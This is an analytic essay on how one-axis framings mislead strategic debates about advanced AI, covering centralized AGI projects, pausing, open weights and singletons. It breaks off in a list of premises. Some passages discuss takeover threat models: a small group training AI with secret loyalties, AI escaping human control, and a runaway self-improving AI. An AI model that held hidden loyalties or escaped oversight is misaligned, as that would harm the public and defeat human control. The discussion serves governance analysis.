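# How single-axis framings distort strategic debates about advanced AI

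## What a one-axis framing is and when it misleads

A single-axis framing presents a decision with many parts as a choice of position on one line. A familiar example is the left-right political spectrum, on which people place views about taxes, immigration and foreign policy that need not go together. An *axis* is the line on which someone ranks positions or outcomes, and a *pole* is either end of it. Strategic debates about advanced AI (who should build the most capable systems, how fast, under what rules and for whose use) often take this form. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a debate that quickly splits into people who want to remove every barrier to development and people who put safety first.

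In July 2026 five proposals for handling powerful AI reached Washington within two weeks, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) placed them all under one question, whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fit the "spread" pole well enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips, but not for a blanket ban on models that anyone can download. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body, with industry money and federal oversight, to test models before release. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow development down. Testing before release and slower development are each compatible with either wide or narrow access. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed both investment in open AI and the employees' request. Axios called this an attempt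 to occupy both sides of the divide, which is accurate only if there is a single divide.

### Four common pairs

The choice between *centralized and distributed* development is about who builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. For example, the United States and its allies could merge their leading companies' efforts into one project or let several compete. A merger would pool compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It would also raise the worry about power concentration, in which a few people or groups control AI and what it can do. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, concludes that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more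 than the number of projects.

*Pause or race* presents a choice about speed. A company faces it when its managers must decide whether to halt the next training run while rivals continue. The Internet Governance Project (2026) traces American policy to two conflicting stories, one in which AI might escape human control and the world should slow down together, and another in which the United States is in a contest with China and should speed up alone. The second story gets much of its force from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how that idea became popular in US policy circles, together with the beliefs that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly. The end point that people fear or hope for is usually superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans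 in nearly every field. The milder word *pacing* means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of capability.

The *open or closed* pair concerns access to frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even if its developer keeps other things private. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is open in this sense, while OpenAI sells access to models whose weights it keeps private.

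*Singleton or multipolar* is the most abstract of the pairs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government with no rival within reach would be an example. In a multipolar world, several independent powers, human or AI, shape the outcome, as the great powers do today.

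### What a comparison of poles takes for granted

A little notation makes it easier to see what happens when someone puts a choice on one axis. Let V(x, z) stand for the value of an outcome, on whatever scale a person uses to compare futures. Here x is the position on the axis, say one project or several, and z is everything else that affects the result: who oversees the builders, how capable the models are, what rival states do. No outcome ever comes with an x and no z. So a person who says that several projects are better than one is comparing two averages, each of the form

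A(x) = Σ p(z | x) · V(x, z)

The average for a pole is the sum of the values of the outcome under each condition that might hold there, with each value multiplied by the probability of that condition. Few people who argue about AI strategy write this calculation out, but anyone who prefers a pole in general has assumed some probabilities for z. Two people who agree about every value of V can still prefer opposite poles because they assume different probabilities.

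Defenders of an axis can fairly reply that the probabilities in the formula depend on x. Someone who talks only about the number of projects may know that oversight matters but think that the number of projects largely determines how good the oversight will be. If they are right, the outcome depends mostly on x, and it is reasonable to argue about x. But their argument then assumes a link from x to z, and that link needs its own evidence.

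Averages from past cases need even more care. In Simpson's paradox, an association between two variables emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021). Suppose, with made-up figures, that a small model does 1 unit of harm if closed and 2 if open, and that a large model does 10 if closed and 20 if open. Openness doubles the harm at either size. But if nine in ten open models are small and nine in ten closed models are large, the average open model does 3.8 units of harm and the average closed model 9.1. Someone who compared only those averages would conclude that openness is the safer policy, but a developer deciding whether to open a particular model needs the comparison at that model's size.

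### Four tests

A comparison of two averages settles a choice only under certain conditions, and each condition gives a test.

V(x, z) uses a single variable x, which is legitimate if the separate things that a pole's label covers move together. The *bundling test* is whether they do. The label "open" does poorly on this test. An AI model has weights, code and training data, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often describe a release as open when they have shared only the weights. Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data, so releasing only the weights does not provide benefits that depend on rebuilding it. When a label fails the bundling test, people use evidence about one component to support a claim about another. The solution is to replace x with several variables and argue about each.

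The *sign test* checks whether a move along the axis stays good, or stays bad, when other conditions change. In the notation, the difference between V at one pole and V at the other should keep the same sign for every plausible z. Open weights are a hard case for this test. According to Axios, they can help people who defend computer systems and keep AI out of the hands of a small group of firms. But once models are better at hacking and at acting on their own, publishing the weights can also release dangerous tools that their developers can neither watch nor take back. Model capability is part of z, and if it can turn a benefit into a harm, "is more openness better?" has no answer until someone specifies how capable a model they mean.

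An axis may also be a poor guide because each pole covers cases that are too different from one another. The *spread test* compares the difference between the poles with the differences within each. Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, friendly or otherwise, and he writes that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". Knowing that the future holds a singleton is therefore little help in deciding whether to welcome it. It is some help, because every singleton can, on Bostrom's account, solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which is why he uses the concept. Open-weight models also vary widely. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on the repository Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. They acknowledge that size is an imperfect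 proxy for capability, but a rule that treats all ten alike because they are open-weight is probably wrong for some of them.

The choice of pole can still matter when an axis fails the spread test. If moving to one pole added five points of value under every condition, the move would be worth making, but it would make little sense to debate it for years while neglecting other conditions worth fifty points.

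The *omission test* is whether any real options have no place on the axis. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose one such option for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want a more resilient AI ecosystem and the means to counter AI-enabled military threats, so that the country can avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI development takes. Their strategy is explicitly neither a plan to win the race to advanced AI nor a plan to restrict the pace of development. No point on a line from "pause" to "race" represents this strategy, and the midpoint, going at medium speed, would be a different policy.

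Conditional plans are a less obvious omission. "We will stop training, and start again if nobody follows" is a rule for choosing a position based on what others do, not a position between stopping and continuing. An axis can represent only positions, so a debate framed by one tends to leave out such rules or treat them as whichever pole they resemble. When a framing fails the omission test, the comparison between its poles may still be correct. The mistake is to conclude that the better pole is the best thing to do.

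Without limits, almost any one-axis framing would fail these tests, because some far-fetched z will reverse the sign of almost any comparison and a clever person can always think of a third option. The tests must therefore be limited to conditions that might plausibly hold and options that somebody could carry out.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They illustrate a choice between one AGI project, which may have strong or weak checks on it, and several, which may operate under good or poor rules.

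| | Well governed | Badly governed | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Several projects | 65 | 35 | 50 |

At even odds, several projects win by 50 to 40. If the probability of strong checks on the single project rises to 80 per cent and nothing else changes, its average becomes 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58, and it wins by 58 to 50. The break-even probability is two thirds. Suppose two analysts accept every value in the table, but one puts the chance of strong checks at 60 per cent and the other at 75. They will support opposite poles, and could argue about centralization for a long time without noticing that they disagree only about that chance.

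The example fails the sign test, because moving from one project to several loses 5 points if governance is good either way but gains 25 if it is bad either way. It also fails the spread test. At even odds the two averages differ by only 10 points, while the good and bad versions differ by 60 for a single project and by 30 for several. Raising the chance of strong checks on the single project from 50 to 80 per cent would add 18 points to its average, more than moving to several projects would gain at even odds. The same increase in the chance of good rules for several projects would raise their average to 59, putting them ahead again by one point.

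Whether it fails the omission test depends on what people can find out before they commit. Suppose a government can try to secure the checks first, merge the projects only if it succeeds, and otherwise leave several in place. If the odds of securing the checks are even, this plan yields 70 half the time and 50 the other half, for an average of 60, which is higher than either pole. At an 80 per cent chance of strong checks, the average is 66. The plan works only if the checks survive the merger, and a critic of centralization might well doubt that they would. People choosing only between "one" and "several" would never have reached that question.

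The table does not show bundling, because it separates the number of projects from the quality of oversight. A speaker who uses "one project" to mean a well-supervised national project has bundled the two and is using the 70 where the 40 belongs.

### When a framing has misled an argument

A framing *misled* an argument if restoring the missing dimension changes the conclusion, or if a forecast that relied on the axis failed. Omission alone is not enough, because every argument leaves something out. In the invented example, a person who ignored oversight and chose several projects was misled if the true chance of strong checks was 80 per cent. If it was 60 per cent, the single project would have scored 46 and several projects would still have scored higher, so the omission did no damage. Similarly, a failed forecast counts against the framing only if the forecast depended on the axis, so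 a failure caused by an unrelated shock does not count.

A dispute from late 2026 shows how the standard applies. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) sorts plans for surviving superintelligence into two categories. Plan A is to work for a global pause. In Plan C, there is no global pause, and the leading safety-minded companies stay ahead of the rest, halt together when they are close to superintelligence, and use their lead for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Alexander argues that "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", sacrifices the chance of Plan C for little or no gain in the chance of Plan A. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that these conclusions do not hold for better plans, in which a company moves its staff to alignment and product work during its pause and resumes training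 if the pause does not cause others to pause.

Alexander's framing misled the argument only if the case against unilateral pauses fails once conditional pauses are considered. Irving has to show this, and not just that Alexander chose a weak version of the opposing view, since Alexander openly says that the categories lump different positions together. If a company that paused conditionally would lose about as much of its lead as one that simply stopped, Alexander's conclusion would largely stand despite the rough categories.

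People can also mistake one position for two. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin compares Plan C with an openly jingoistic call for American acceleration. He argues that the two differ in tone but are functionally almost the same, because both rest on the idea that we are the good guys and so should build powerful AI first. This seems right about what the favoured companies are meant to do now under either plan. But in Buterin's own summary of Plan C, the companies also pause at the critical point and turn to making their AI safe. Whether that is a real difference depends on whether they would keep to it with rivals close behind, which is again a question about z.

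### The case for one axis

Simple frames are useful because many decisions really are yes or no. A legislator votes for or against a bill, and a board approves or refuses a training run. At that moment every consideration has to be reduced to a single comparison, and the formula for A(x) does this by turning any number of conditions into one figure for each option. The reasonable complaint against one-axis arguments is that people use them too early. For months before the vote, a bill's drafters can change what is in it, and a debate for or against "regulation" gives them little help.

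Simple frames are also easier to remember and pass on. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, found that they mostly placed AI systems on a single line from tool to coworker, although earlier research had treated the user's autonomy and the machine's autonomy as separate. It warns people who hope to steer AI's future that nuanced messages may not spread easily. The study presents this as an interpretation, not a measured effect, but it is plausible, since a policy with five variables is hard to explain to a busy official.

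The July 2026 petition of AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", is the best recent evidence that a simple request can get people to act together. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives signed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, who are fierce competitors, both endorsed it. The core of the letter, which Willison (2026) quotes, is one sentence asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This request is short and can be answered yes or no, but it isn't one-dimensional. It sits at neither pole of the pause-or-race axis, because the signatories asked for the ability to slow down and left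 open when to use it.

Some defenders go further and hold that their axis is the one that matters. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding stopping AI too much. Grace considers the stakes of over-regulation minuscule beside those of under-regulation, and expects that clumsy regulation will very often slow AI unintentionally, which Grace puts in the same category as stopping it. This amounts to claiming that the axis passes the sign and spread tests, because more restraint is better under nearly all plausible conditions and the gap between too little and too much is far larger than the differences between one regulation and another. If that is true, insisting on more dimensions wastes valuable time.

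It is a substantive claim, however, and others who favour restraint do not treat restraint as the whole question. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, counts it as one of three "security factors", along with progress in making new capabilities safe and the ability to judge how much risk a given development carries. Carlsmith defines restraint as the ability to hold back capabilities *when* safety requires it, and a society that cannot judge risk will not know when that is. Grace can reply that slowing down by mistake does little harm, so society can slow down without knowing whether safety requires it. How much harm it does depends on who slows down, who does not, and what they do with the time.

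## One Western AGI project or several

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations, and MeriTalk reported that AGI came first among them. The commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War, so the comparison suggests one organization with one budget and one chain of command.

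Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, had something looser in mind. He told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, as it had with industry for the atomic bomb and the Apollo programme. The commission left the details to the executive branch. Kuiken wanted the United States to reach AGI first, thought it should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time, and preferred an American government with AGI to a Chinese one. These are reasons to hurry and to involve the state, but none of them requires the companies to merge.

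*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a fuller plan, in which the US government, its democratic allies and leading Western companies would form one partnership. Cost is a large part of the argument. A frontier training run cost between $10 million and $100 million at the time, and on past trends would cost a thousand times as much within a decade. The computing cluster would cost about ten times as much as the run. Few companies or states could pay that alone. The partnership would be modelled on the US-led F-35 fighter programme, which gives allies that contribute more earlier access and more of the technology, but which also became notorious for delays and cost overruns. It would begin with a pilot and absorb the remaining private and national projects only if things went well, so for years it would be one project among several.

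Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines the most literal kind of Manhattan Project, one under direct government control, without taking a position on whether it should happen. One legal route might be the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. A government that took up the necessary compute could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without nationalizing any company. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as a way to give government orders priority, and thinks nationalization very unlikely. The US government would have to pay trillions of dollars or expropriate the owners, and it has had little practice at nationalization for decades.

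### What would change with one project

Forethought starts from a more abstract comparison between the West having several AGI projects and having only one, either because the projects merged or because a government shut down all but the leader. The group's note, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, sorts the effects under racing, power concentration and information security (protecting model weights and research secrets).

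Competition gives developers a reason to hurry, which may lead them to neglect safety. A single Western project would reduce this pressure, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can compete too, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Rivals also sometimes push each other towards more safety, for instance by scrutinizing each other's systems.

Forethought does not take a position on whether a single Western project would help or hurt in competition with China. Pooling all Western compute might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead has time to slow down once AI passes human level and becomes most dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan to hold the project back. A large government project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive, and a government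 that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically harder to pause.

Forethought gives no formula, but most of these considerations fit into one:

T = u × (1 − q) × (L + s − b − r)

T is the time the United States can expect to spend on caution, and L is its lead over China with several projects. A merger adds s months to that lead through pooled compute, but subtracts b months through bureaucracy, lost innovation and Chinese obstruction, and another r months because China speeds up. The probability that China steals the weights is q, and a theft is assumed for simplicity to wipe out the lead. The fraction of its remaining lead that the United States would give up to be careful is u.

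A merger can increase or reduce the time spent on caution, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that several projects would have a lead of 12 months, a 30 per cent risk of theft and a government willing to spend half its lead on caution. That gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 12 = 4.2 months of caution. A merger that lengthens the lead to 15 months and cuts the risk of theft to 20 per cent raises the figure to 6 months. But if the politics of the merger also reduce u, the share of the lead spent on caution, from 50 to 30 per cent, the figure falls to 3.6 months. The country would then have a longer lead and more secure weights, but spend less time on caution than without the merger.

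It is clearer that merging the projects would concentrate power. A merged project would hold more resources than any of its predecessors, and no Western competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems. Without competitors pushing it to offer better products sooner and at lower prices, it could keep its strongest models and leave everyone else with much weaker ones. Because a government has limited attention, it would probably become more closely entangled with one project than with any of several. Forethought's most extreme concern is a coup. A small group in charge of the West's only frontier systems could train them to have secret loyalties to particular people, and few outsiders would have the skill to notice.

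The size of the effect is uncertain because power may concentrate heavily even with several projects, and a single project could come with restraints. For example, many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, and the law could stop it from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such restraints would be as robust as competition. A company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, while a monopoly that shares its models because of a policy can stop sharing them when the policy changes.

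A single project could be easier or harder to secure than several. Thieves would have fewer security systems to attack, and the project could draw on government protection and a larger budget. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might try harder and start earlier, before the defences were ready. If it were much larger than the separate projects combined, its extra staff and buildings might also give attackers more ways in. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep dangerous models from less capable actors than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive than before.

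### A best guess and its weak points

Forethought concludes, with much uncertainty, that centralizing Western AGI development would probably be net bad because it would concentrate power. It expects only small benefits, because it thinks China would speed up too, regulation could feasibly control the worst of the race between Western companies, and the US government would be able and willing to secure several projects. Forethought is more confident that the question is uncertain than that its own conclusion is right, and it argues that no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

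Each of those expectations could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project can be made secure enough, or regulation will fail to restrain Western companies. China might lack the compute to speed up. Someone might design a single project with robust protection against coups, though Forethought has not yet seen such a design. Forethought's view also depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent, which it notes is lower than many people's estimates. It has not modelled the trade-off between that risk and the risk from concentrated power. Someone who thinks AI takeover is far more likely could reasonably prefer one project, if they also expect a merger to reduce the risk of takeover.

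The group mainly recommends working towards a good version of either arrangement, on the grounds that good and bad versions of each differ much more than the two arrangements do. This recommendation does not depend on the guess. A single project could be an unaccountable monopoly run by people close to the government, or an accountable one that sells access widely. Several projects could face regulation that wastes their time and prevents nothing, or regulation that reliably prevents disasters.

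This seems plausible, but Forethought supports it by describing extremes, which are always far apart. A decision should rest on the differences between versions that could realistically happen. If every version of a single project that Washington would actually create had weak checks, the number of projects would matter more and the choice of version less. Forethought lists which versions are feasible as one of the things that could change its mind.

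### Is centralization inevitable?

Some people consider the comparison pointless because they expect AGI development to be centralized eventually, so they think it is better to push for a good central project now. Forethought agrees that this conclusion follows from the prediction but disputes the prediction itself, for which it has encountered three arguments.

One argument for expecting a single project is economies of scale, since training may become so expensive that only one project can afford it. Forethought replies that rising costs point to fewer projects, not necessarily to one. If AGI earns total revenue R and each project costs C, then n equal competitors can cover their costs as long as R/n is at least C, so there is room for two if revenue is at least double the cost. Antitrust law also works against monopoly. Belfield's forecasts are consistent with there being several projects,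 since they rule out universities, start-ups and almost all companies but leave a few giants and their partners. However, Forethought's reply treats R as fixed. Competition usually drives prices down, so two companies may together earn less than a monopolist would.

Another argument is that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project could use its systems to build better ones and keep widening its lead. Forethought is very concerned about this but thinks that good rules could make it unlikely. A government could place outside overseers in the project and make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one (effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more processing). These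 measures would limit a lead if a government imposed them early enough, but a government competing with China might not be willing to impose them on its own national champion.

Finally, some expect the government to take over for national security reasons. Forethought agrees that it will want to be heavily involved, but points out that defence contracts and public-private partnerships would also allow that, as in Kuiken's description of the proposed Manhattan Project. *All Watched Over*, an essay from July 2026, makes the point more broadly. It accepts that more computation brings more intelligence and that power may concentrate by default, but argues that people and legislators can still choose how to trade efficiency and safety against individual autonomy.

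### The case for a single project

A supporter of one project could accept most of Forethought's argument about power and still be right, if the danger from AI itself is large enough. Suppose that each of five projects independently has a 10 per cent chance of building an AI that escapes human control, and that a single escape would cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single project could be four times as dangerous as each of the five and still be slightly safer than all of them together. The same reasoning applies to theft, because a thief needs to get into only one project.

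That calculation overstates the risk if the projects use similar methods and so make similar mistakes. If all five would fail together or not at all, the risk is 10 per cent however many there are. The calculation also assumes that one escape is enough. Someone who expects other AI systems to help with defence would reject that assumption. But the calculation explains why people who agree about the dangers of monopoly can disagree about a merger.

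There is also a practical security argument for a single project. Belfield reported that in 2024 no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, but defence against states requires the fourth or fifth. Reaching those levels would involve intrusive vetting, advance approval for foreign travel and work in windowless rooms. Staff would dislike this and research would slow down, so companies are unlikely to do it unless the government requires all of them to and helps them. Forethought would answer that the government can do this for several companies. It can, but each additional company means another workforce to vet and more buildings to guard.

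A single project would also make it easier to stop development, whereas a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models, and emergency pauses that either staff or leaders could start. But the government would probably have set the project up to win a race. Hastings-Woodhouse wants its leaders to be ready to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they cannot do so safely, but a project with that much power might ignore its board.

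### What "centralized" covers

So far, "centralized" has meant that one project builds AGI. People also use the word to describe who owns the compute, where it is located, who sets the rules, who gets access and who can check what goes on. Any of these can be concentrated without the others.

This is easiest to see in hardware. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain that policy discussions often confuse two ways of spreading a training run over many places. In distributed training, one organization coordinates work in data centres that are far apart. In decentralised training, a community contributes the compute without a central organization to coordinate it. In both, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites then synchronize their copies. Newer algorithms often reduce the communication this requires by a factor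 of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough.

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many parties and how many places are involved. xAI trained Grok 3 in one place, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites, and many contributors in many places trained INTELLECT-1. The fourth combination, many parties with their compute in one place, had no example. Belfield's partnership would come close, because its members would jointly pay for a cluster in the United States.

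Distributed training reinforces the dominance of the largest companies by helping them get around the shortage of electricity at any one site. Decentralised training could weaken that dominance, though Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead. It could also leave nobody able to switch off a dangerous model. Distributed training complicates the security argument for a merger, because one owner with clusters in ten places would have the power of a single project but would have to protect ten sites from thieves.

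Rules can also be centralized without changing the number of AGI projects. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) study whether a single global institution should oversee AI, and say explicitly that centralization is a matter of degree. A central body can resolve contradictions that persist when governance is split among separate bodies. For example, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons for many years, although they are potent greenhouse gases. But large institutions are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree on a 38 per cent cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful interests may do well among many small bodies too, because they can afford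 to send people to every meeting.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on design, and that a badly designed central institution could be worse than none. They also describe a trade-off between strict rules and wide participation, which recent American policy illustrates. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for voluntary cooperation with frontier developers, after rejecting an earlier version. Fortune (2026) quoted him as not wanting to "get in the way of" the American lead.

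The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here just means AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes four commitments on internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent board committee. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Basu (2026) summarized the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

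In December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place, agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for the controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Accord centralizes the wording of the promises but lets each company choose its own auditor.

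The table compares this arrangement with two of the proposed single projects.

| | Government-run project | Allied partnership | Companies under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | The government | States and companies together | Rival companies |
| Who controls the compute | Probably the government | The partners jointly | The companies and their suppliers |
| Where it stands | Undecided | Probably close together in the United States | Many sites |
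| Who sets the rules | Project leaders and a board with legal authority | Mainly the US government, after consulting its partners | Each company, within shared commitments |
| Who gets access | Undecided | Participating states and licensed organizations | Whomever the companies choose |
| Who can check | Internal auditors and a separate risk team | Outside evaluators, perhaps an international agency | An auditor hired by each company, and a board committee |

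### Hybrid designs

If these features can be separated, designers can centralize some and leave others dispersed. Forethought suggests a central project that does only pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of building a model) and safety testing. The project would have to share models close to the state of the art with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Dangerous training would happen in one place, while customers could still choose among suppliers.

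Belfield describes something similar for the allied partnership, using an analogy to nuclear power. A central plant enriches uranium and sends it under guard to power stations, and inspectors check that nobody diverts it. In the same way, the partnership could transfer model weights to licensed organizations in each country. Inspectors would have to watch for copying and for adaptations that gave a model dangerous abilities. The drawback is that every licensee with a copy of the weights is another place from which they could be stolen. The partnership could instead keep the weights and give users only remote access, but then it could also cut them off.

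The opposite hybrid keeps several builders and centralizes only the decision to train significantly more capable AI, for which companies would need a central body's approval. Forethought offers this as a way to stop them from cutting corners on safety. It would go much further than the Accord, because the body could refuse. It would also concentrate some power, since whoever controlled the approvals could favour one company over the rest.

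### Applying the four tests

The choice between one project and several fails the omission test because it leaves out a real option, a central approval body over rival companies. It also fails the bundling test because it treats ownership, location and rules as one question. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 under one coordinator at many sites, and the Accord sets common commitments for companies that build separately. Evidence that a single site is easier to guard, or that companies need common rules, therefore does not by itself support merging them under one owner.

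The sign test gives a mixed result. Merging Western AGI projects into one could lengthen or shorten the American lead and increase or reduce theft by China, depending mainly on how China responds. It would concentrate power under nearly all plausible conditions, though the amount varies. So the axis is a better guide for someone who worries mostly about monopoly than for someone who worries mostly about China.

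Belfield's comparison of private, national and allied projects, which ranks them on seven properties, is useful for the spread test. For avoiding harmful races, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, the allied project ranks first, the several private companies second and the national project last, so the two kinds of single project are at opposite ends. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and Belfield says the field has no consensus. But anyone who shares them cannot say whether one project would be safer than several without knowing whose project it would be.

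Forethought notes that a good single project and good multiple projects probably go together, because both need the US government to do its job well. Better government therefore does not simply favour the single project. The invented values used earlier were 70 for a single project if well governed and 10 if badly governed, and 65 and 35 for several projects. If g is the chance that the government is competent under either arrangement, the single project scores 10 + 60g and several projects score 35 + 30g, which are equal when g is five sixths. This break-even is higher than the two thirds found when only the single project's governance improved, because a government that could supervise one project well could probably regulate several well too.

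The framing has clearly distorted one argument, the claim that national security makes a single project inevitable. That conclusion does not follow, because a government can get involved without merging the projects. This problem does not undermine Forethought's own guess against centralization, since the group considered the other conditions before making it.

Defenders of the axis can still reasonably reply that the number of projects affects how long the other safeguards last, because a government can abolish a board or an access rule more easily than it can recreate a competitor after a merger. This reply depends on the companies remaining rivals. Duball reports that after the September meeting at the White House, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the developers were "moving together as one". If they came to act together on more than safety, they would check one another much less than the same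 number of rivals would.

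## One dominant power or many

If rival AI companies kept their separate names and owners but acted together on everything important, it would be hard to say whether they were one power or several. The same difficulty arises in the larger debate about whether very capable AI will lead to a singleton, meaning a single dominant power, or a multipolar world with many powers. That debate is about who can overrule whom once the technology exists, which is a different question from how many Western AGI projects there are to build it.

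### Bostrom's broad definition

A singleton has one supreme agency, which controls even taxes and the division of territory. It could be a world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. Bostrom adds that if all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those cultures and their values would together count as an agency. A moral code that told its followers to favour one another would also count as one, if enough people kept it and could detect cheats well enough that everyone else had reason to join.

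Whether a world is a singleton depends on whether some agency can settle disputes at the highest level and enforce the settlement, not on how many actors there are. A singleton can contain a great variety of people and organizations pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It might even be a machine that guarantees security, leaves everything else alone, and goes almost unnoticed by its inhabitants. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

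The concept of a singleton is so broad that two people can both favour one and want very different things. In the comments on *singletons rule ok*, a 2008 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one reader objected that if a shared moral code is enough to count as a singleton, we already live in one and nobody would mind keeping it. This objection overstates the problem, because no moral code today can stop a great power from defying it.

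Later reference entries differ in how much of this breadth they keep. The EA Forum entry requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent, with or without a world government. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry, last updated in 2020, still uses Bostrom's definition, but its first example is an AGI that has been through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Its second is a world government with mind control and surveillance. Readers who learn the word there will probably picture a runaway machine or a tyranny.

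### The Hanson and Yudkowsky debate

Much of the narrowing probably goes back to an argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They argued on blogs in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript. In Yudkowsky's scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team combines its own insights with published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI improves until it can outcompete the rest of the world.

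Yudkowsky knew of other kinds of singleton, and mentioned a federated world government with its own military and a "galactic operating system" that 80 per cent of the population could control by voting. But the dispute was about whether technology would give one local group the *option* of becoming a singleton, which is only one of the routes Bostrom's definition allows.

The proposition for the 2011 debate held that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky then suggested shorter labels for the two sides, "highly centralized" and "highly decentralized", and Hanson remarked that these left a middle ground. The labels also left out the historical baseline. Hanson estimated that about half the spread of farming came from the first farmers expanding and half from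 other people copying them. If the first movers in AI ended up with 60 per cent of the world, they would exceed that baseline, but the holders of the other 40 per cent might still be able to resist them, in which case there would be no singleton.

The two men may also have been discussing different periods. James Miller, who contributed a guest post, pointed out that Hanson's claim was about the years after people learn to run human brains as software, while Yudkowsky's was about the time after an intelligence explosion. If those events were far enough apart, both men could be right, with many powers in the first period and one dominant power in the second.

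### Why one power might pull ahead

The argument from self-improving AI to a single power has four premises:

- AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself or its successors.
- The leader improves so quickly that its rivals cannot catch up or copy it in time.
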